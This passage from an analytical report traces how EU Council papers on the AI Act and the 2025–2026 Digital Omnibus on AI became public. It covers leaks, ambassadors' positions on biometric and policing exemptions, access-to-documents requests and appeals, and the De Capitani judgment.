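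*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) quotes a paper that France sent to the Council on 24 November 2023, the date of the Presidency's note. France wanted police to be able to search for people displaying a religious belief or political opinion, for example by wearing a badge, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. This request closely resembles the "specific crime or threat" exception. Because the two documents have the same date, it is hard to know who influenced whom, though the Presidency had been consulting delegations in writing since 9 November.

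### The dispute over foundation models

Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, that companies use to build many different applications. Parliament wanted the Act to impose duties directly on their developers. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for fewer rules in a joint paper. *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that their intervention led parliamentary officials to walk out of the negotiations. Neither IAPP nor Henning reproduces the joint paper or explains how it became public.

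The Council's notes leave out this quarrel between governments. On 17 October the Council asked ambassadors for early views on "landing zones" for foundation models, which were broad outlines of a deal without legal wording. The note of 28 November, written after the three countries had intervened, contained full draft articles. The Presidency said only that it had taken account of the "most recent feedback from the delegations".

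Its draft kept binding rules but described them as "very limited". Developers of all general-purpose models would have to evaluate and document them and publish a summary of the training content. Extra duties would apply to models with "systemic risk". The draft presumed that a model had the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and that it had a significant market impact if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Developers could show compliance by following a code of practice.

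Ambassadors approved the revised mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate*. To follow the dispute, readers needed the official papers to see what the Council was prepared to offer and the press reports to see which governments had been resisting binding rules. Henning reported that negotiators seemed to have settled the rules on foundation models after their first sitting, and that the bans and police exemptions took longer.

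### The full text in January 2024

After the political deal, officials drafted the legal text, which member states received on the afternoon of Sunday 21 January 2024. The next day Luca Bertuzzi, technology editor of the news site Euractiv, posted the whole 892-page, four-column table. He called this a "rather unprecedented decision" and justified it by the public attention to the law. Shortly afterwards Laura Caroli, a senior adviser in the European Parliament, shared a 258-page version containing only the agreed text. IAPP describes both as leaks, but does not identify who gave Bertuzzi the table or say whether anyone had authorised Caroli to publish.

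This leak came while governments could still object. The working party was due to meet that Wednesday, and ambassadors were to vote on 2 February. Bertuzzi reported that national officials would not have time to analyse the entire text, and that France was considering whether it could gather enough countries to block the law. About a week later, France was still leading efforts to change parts of the text, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions*.

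The law firm Schönherr quickly reissued the draft as *AI-Act Draft* (2024), which contains only the agreed column and keeps the original's timestamp, 17:11 on 21 January. Readers could now see details that the December announcements had not covered, such as a recital that excludes from "biometric categorisation" the filters that let online shoppers preview a product on their own face.

Reading the text quickly led to mistakes. IAPP's research director highlighted a 36-month delay before the duties for high-risk systems would apply, and thought people had missed it in December. In the Act as adopted in 2024, that delay covered only AI in products already subject to other EU safety laws, while the duties for most other high-risk uses were to apply after 24 months. Even so, companies and campaigners learned more from a hasty reading of the actual text than from a careful reading of press releases.

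Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, also helped make earlier drafts accessible by assembling a public collection of documents on the Act. The copy on the *Documents* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 20 Council papers from November 2021 to November 2022, including successive Presidency drafts.

### What ambassadors said

In ST 15688/23 the Presidency wrote that member states had "very limited flexibilities" on the bans, without naming any of the states. The journalists' consortium Investigate Europe published the names in January 2025, in its analysis of more than 100 documents from Coreper meetings, including minutes. Maggiore and colleagues say they "obtained" the papers, but not how. They also interviewed people present at the negotiations.

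According to the minutes, France's representative told ambassadors on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position at a later meeting. In November 2023 Greece demanded that any ban on live biometric surveillance explicitly exclude prisons and border areas. France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted to let police use live facial recognition for a longer list of crimes. The Council text on netzpolitik.org lists 19 categories of crime, and the adopted Act lists 16.

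The minutes also help readers interpret the Presidency's own notes. In October 2023 Spain's ambassador called predictive policing, the use of algorithms to forecast who will commit a crime, "an important tool" for law enforcement. A month later Spain, as Presidency, proposed to ban it only "in a limited and targeted way". Spain was writing the compromise on a practice it used at home, and it did not disclose this in the note. Other governments also wanted a narrow ban, so Spain may have been reporting the majority view.

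Investigate Europe has strong evidence about who asked for exemptions, because it comes from minutes and France's own paper. Its conclusions about what the exemptions permit are more open to challenge. Investigate Europe opens its article with the claim that governments "will have the power" to track people in public and to use facial recognition against them for their suspected beliefs. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer quoted in the same article, disagrees. He is "very critical" of governments' use of algorithms, but says an exception in the Act does not mean a practice is allowed. He says national and constitutional laws still protect fundamental rights, and he expects the exemptions to have little practical effect.

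Ekker is right about the law. An exemption lifts one prohibition but does not give police a new power. Even the Council's December text let police use live facial recognition only where national law provided for it, and normally only with a judge's prior approval. Those safeguards do not cover areas outside the Act, such as national security. But Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, points to EU court rulings from 2020 and 2022 under which private companies that assist with national security remain subject to EU law.

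His prediction about practical effects is less certain. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Investigate Europe that oversight mostly begins after a violation, and that the people affected often can't complain. Someone wrongly singled out by police software might win in a constitutional court years later, but a ban in the Act could have kept the software out of use.

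## Requests since the Act was adopted, 2024 to 2026

In 2025 two applicants used AsktheEU.org to ask the Council for papers on harmonised standards and common specifications under the AI Act. The Act's rules for high-risk AI depend heavily on technical standards, which were not ready when it became law in 2024. A company that follows a harmonised standard from the European standards bodies can presume that its system meets the Act's requirements. If the standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission may write substitutes called common specifications.

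### Michael Veale and the three redacted sections

On 8 March 2025 Michael Veale, a law scholar at University College London, requested document WK 10046/22. The Commission wrote this informal paper in July 2022 to set out a "horizontal" approach to common specifications, one that would apply across different laws. The Austrian Parliament's listing, *Commission non-paper on a horizontal approach on common specifications* (2022), shows that the paper went to working parties on industry and on construction products, so it was not specifically about AI.

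The Council of the EU's *Public access to documents* (2025), a note to delegations, contains the request, the Council's first reply and the appeal, so both sides' reasoning is public. The General Secretariat extended its deadline on 31 March and replied on 10 April, releasing the paper without sections 3, 4 and 5. It had consulted the Commission as the paper's author, and the Commission had insisted on removing those sections.

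The Commission's objection was mainly about negotiations. It argued that the three sections were directly related to a legislative process "about to commence", which it did not name. It said disclosure would reveal legal advice, strategic considerations and possible policy positions too early, and it wanted legislators to be free from "premature public scrutiny". Most of these arguments belong under Article 4(3) of the access regulation, which protects decision-making and allows refusal only if disclosure would cause serious harm. But the General Secretariat cited only Article 4(2), which protects legal advice. It did not identify any passage as legal advice or explain how disclosure would make future advice less frank, although *Turco* requires both. It also wrote that it "has to refuse" full access, although the regulation required it only to consult the Commission.

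Veale appealed the same day. He had not seen the deleted text, so he argued from what he thought it contained. He expected section 3 to explain how the Commission adopts implementing acts and whom it must inform, which is common knowledge. He thought sections 4 and 5 matched Article 41 of the AI Act, and he quoted the article at length. It lets the Commission adopt common specifications if it has asked for a standard and one of four things has happened:

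- the standards bodies have not accepted the request;
- the standard is late;
- the standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights;
- the standard does not comply with the request.

Another condition is that the EU's Official Journal does not already list a suitable standard and the Commission does not expect it to list one within a reasonable period. Veale argued that a description of public law could not seriously undermine a decision, and that the AI Act process had already concluded.

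This was guesswork, and it had gaps. The Commission wrote its paper about two years before the Act's adoption, so the paper cannot have described the final Article 41. A lawyer's opinion can also be confidential even when the law it discusses is public. Veale mostly attacked the decision-making exception, which the General Secretariat had not cited, but this was reasonable because the reasons given for the refusal did not match its legal ground.

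The Council extended its deadline to 2 June. Veale's thread, *Commission non-paper on a horizontal approach on common specifications*, shows that it then told him a tight timetable of meetings would delay the decision until 5 June. By 15 May, delegations had received a draft reply granting full access, in a second note called *Public access to documents* (2025).

The draft cites *Turco* and *Pech* on the benefits of openness and concludes that the public interest in release outweighed the need to protect legal advice. It does not discuss whether the three sections were legal advice or whether releasing them would do any harm. The Council therefore gave Veale the paper without having to decide whether the redactions had been lawful. It added that its decision did "under no circumstances constitute a precedent". Later applicants can quote the decision, but it gives them little to use because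 the Council did not explain why the public interest in this paper was so strong.

The Council sent its final reply as a letter with attachments. The covering message does not give the outcome, but AsktheEU.org marks the request as successful, which fits the draft. In 2025 the Council considered 93 documents on appeal, in confirmatory applications, and released 17 in full, according to its draft annual report.

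### The September 2025 presentations

The second applicant was Alexander Schmalenberger, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing who had asked Parliament for the trilogue text in 2023. In *Presentations held during 23 September 2025 meeting*, he asked the Council for the slides shown that day to the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society. He had seen them mentioned in a document on the Council's website. The General Secretariat answered with two letters and several attachments, and the site marks this request as successful too.

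One set of slides, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), is on the Council's server, still marked LIMITE, though it is unclear whether the Council put it there because of this request. The slides describe the work of JTC 21, the committee writing the AI standards for the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply. The committee expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. It explained that the work was highly technical, consensus took time, and many of its experts had never drafted a standard.

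Companies might therefore have had to comply with the rules before they had any standards to follow. Two months after the meeting, the Commission proposed to delay the rules.

### The asylum papers in case T-590/23

The lawsuit that ended in a new judgment on WK papers in October 2025 also began with a request on AsktheEU.org. On 6 March 2023, in *List WK documents (Feb16th until March 06th 2023)*, De Capitani asked for 33 WK papers on several bills. The Council released 27 in full and three in part, and refused three. His list included governments' comments on the AI Liability Directive, a proposal on compensation for harm caused by AI. None of the three refused papers concerned that directive, so the Council must have released the comments at least in part while the proposal was still pending.

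De Capitani accepted that security might justify refusing access to a presentation on an online visa platform, but he contested the other two refusals. Those covered compilations of governments' comments on asylum bills, one of them about Eurodac, an EU database of biometric data. The General Secretariat had argued that publishing recent national positions would seriously undermine the strategy of current and future Presidencies. De Capitani replied that Parliament and the Council are jointly responsible for a law and should not treat negotiations as a chess game, and that national positions would show which arguments could win a majority. The Council confirmed its refusal on 14 July 2023.

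The General Court annulled that refusal in *Emilio De Capitani v Council of the European Union* (2025) because the Council's reasons were "general and abstract". The Council had written that the subject was sensitive, that the comments were preliminary, and that disclosing them would reveal trade-offs and weaken its negotiating position with Parliament. Finland argued that the same reasoning would fit any paper compiling national positions on a sensitive bill, and the court agreed. The Council said it had kept its reasons short to avoid revealing what it was protecting. But the judges, who had read both papers, found that the Council could have described their contents and context without revealing any government's position.

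France gave more specific reasons in court, saying that the Eurodac paper contained security information about the system's limitations and that hostile actors could use the papers to disrupt the negotiations. The General Court refused to consider these arguments because the Council had not included them in its decision.

This reasoning applies to AI bills as well as asylum bills, because the Council compiles governments' comments on both in the same kind of paper. It cannot refuse access merely because the comments are provisional or the subject is contentious. Migration before a European election was not sensitive enough to justify a refusal, so AI regulation is unlikely to be. A refusal with specific reasons might have a better chance of being upheld. For example, comments on how police use biometric systems might contain the kind of security detail that France described.

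The judgment came almost 32 months after the request. The Council had already made both papers public in September 2024, four months after the asylum laws were adopted. De Capitani had to pay half his own legal costs because he lost on a second point.

De Capitani wanted the Council to put the papers it had sent him in its public register. The court held this claim inadmissible. The regulation requires institutions to make documents directly accessible only "as far as possible", and the individual right of access does not include a right to have a document published. The Council's silence on publication was therefore not a decision he could challenge, and he had not asked for publication in his request.

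De Capitani has appealed, and the case, C-13/26 P, was pending before the Court of Justice in April 2026. He had won on the refusal, so his appeal presumably concerns publication. The Council's draft annual report does not mention an appeal by the Council.

El Harch, in *Reasserting Transparency Standards in EU Legislative Procedures*, calls the judgment "necessary and insufficient". She argues that courts review refusals one document at a time and cannot order the Council to change how it keeps and publishes its papers. She is right about the courts, but the Council had already changed one important practice before the judgment.

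### A register entry for every working paper

Since 1 January 2025, each new WK paper has appeared in the register straight away instead of in a later list, so applicants can find out that it exists while governments are still discussing it. This change meets one of the Meijers Committee's demands. The judgment came ten months later, so it cannot have caused the change. The Ombudsman had criticised the Council's handling of requests for legislative documents in December 2024, but the Council had probably planned the change by then.

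The papers remain LIMITE by default. The Council of the EU reports that 87.9% of the legislative documents it added to the register in 2025 are fully public. Most of these additions were WK papers, and many of the WK papers it added that year dated from before 2025. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of how soon a paper on a pending bill becomes public.

The Council received a record 3,881 requests in 2025, up from 2,083 in 2021. The eight people who sent the most requests all work for the same public affairs consultancy, and together they sent more than a fifth of the total. This gives some support to the Council's old worry that lobbyists will use its papers. It also suggests that professionals already know how to get these papers, and that a register entry is more useful to people who can't monitor the Council for a living.

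### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to amend the Act, was the first real test of the new register for AI policy. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start only once standards or other support were available, with final deadlines in December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council moved quickly because the high-risk rules were otherwise due to apply on 2 August 2026. Ambassadors approved a negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026, less than four months after the proposal, compared with almost 20 months for the Council's position on the original Act.

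Several of the Council's papers on the omnibus are now on its server, all marked LIMITE. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus and Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025) compiles first comments from 14 governments. In *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), the Danish Presidency asked governments whether they accepted a delay and, if so, how long it should be and who should decide when it ended. It asked for first answers within days, although it thought consultations with national parliaments were probably still under way. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) contains Bulgaria's answers, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains comments from 21 governments on a later compromise text. A note of 30 April 2026 prepared ambassadors for the third and last trilogue.

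These copies do not show when the Council made them public, but copies in a search index give the latest possible release date for each.

| Paper | Date of paper | Online no later than | Stage of the talks by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comments from 14 governments | 8 December 2025 | 12 February 2026 | Council still preparing its mandate |
| Presidency's questions on the delay | 10 December 2025 | June 2026 | After the deal |
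| Bulgaria's answers | 23 February 2026 | April 2026 | Trilogues |
| Comments from 21 governments | 5 March 2026 | June 2026 | After the deal |
| Note on the third trilogue | 30 April 2026 | August 2026 | After the deal |

A Council of the EU paper with the Commission's answers to questions from governments was also online by April. One question was whether the Commission had considered ruling out sanctions as a way to lighten the duty to train staff in using AI.

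The Council therefore published at least some national positions while it was still negotiating. Bulgaria's answers were online within weeks, whereas the Council had deleted Bulgaria's remarks from the table it released in January 2022. The first comments took at most 66 days to appear, compared with 68 days for the earlier table. But readers may have had only four weeks before ministers settled the Council's position in 2026, whereas they had more than ten months in 2022.

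Journalists were faster. Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission’s ambitions to simplify AI Act* described the Cyprus Presidency's first compromise text before governments met to discuss it on 30 January. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* then reported on 226 pages of national comments dated 11 February, which the agency "was able to consult". It names the governments behind each position. Bulgaria, Germany, Denmark and Finland wanted to keep the original timetable for the high-risk rules, and Czechia suggested August 2028. Only France clearly supported dropping a duty to register certain systems that their providers do not consider high-risk.

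Subscribers could learn a lot from the article but could not check it. It reports that several governments had reservations about letting the Commission apply some rules early, and in the next paragraph that governments unanimously agreed to give it that option. Readers would need the comments to tell which is right. The Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* lists what appears to be the same compilation by title, so applicants had at least one public reference to cite in a request.

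The note of 30 April is the most sensitive of these papers. Parliament wanted to move some or all of the product laws in section A of the Act's Annex I to section B, where AI in those products would mostly follow the rules for each sector instead of the Act's own. The Presidency recorded "near unanimous opposition" among governments. It had nevertheless offered Parliament a package of compromises that it called "very generous", which Parliament rejected on 28 April. In the note, the Presidency therefore asked ambassadors to choose among four options, from offering nothing more to moving the law on machinery into section B.

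If Parliament's negotiators had seen this list before the trilogue on 6 May, they would have had good reason to hold out for the last option. The Ombudsman allowed the Council to withhold this kind of strategy until a compromise was reached, and the Council had released the list by August. The deadline for answering a request made on 30 April would in any case have fallen well after the trilogue. Ambassadors confirmed the deal on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026).

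No confirmatory application about the omnibus has come to light, though one may exist. *Public access to documents* (2026), a further note that the Council circulated in February 2026, contains an application about the proposed regulation on child sexual abuse. An appeal over the omnibus would have had little time to make a difference. In 2025 the Council took an average of 17 working days to answer a first request and 30 to decide an appeal. At that pace, someone who had requested the first national comments on 8 December and appealed as soon as the Council refused would have waited until late February for a decision, when the comments were already online.
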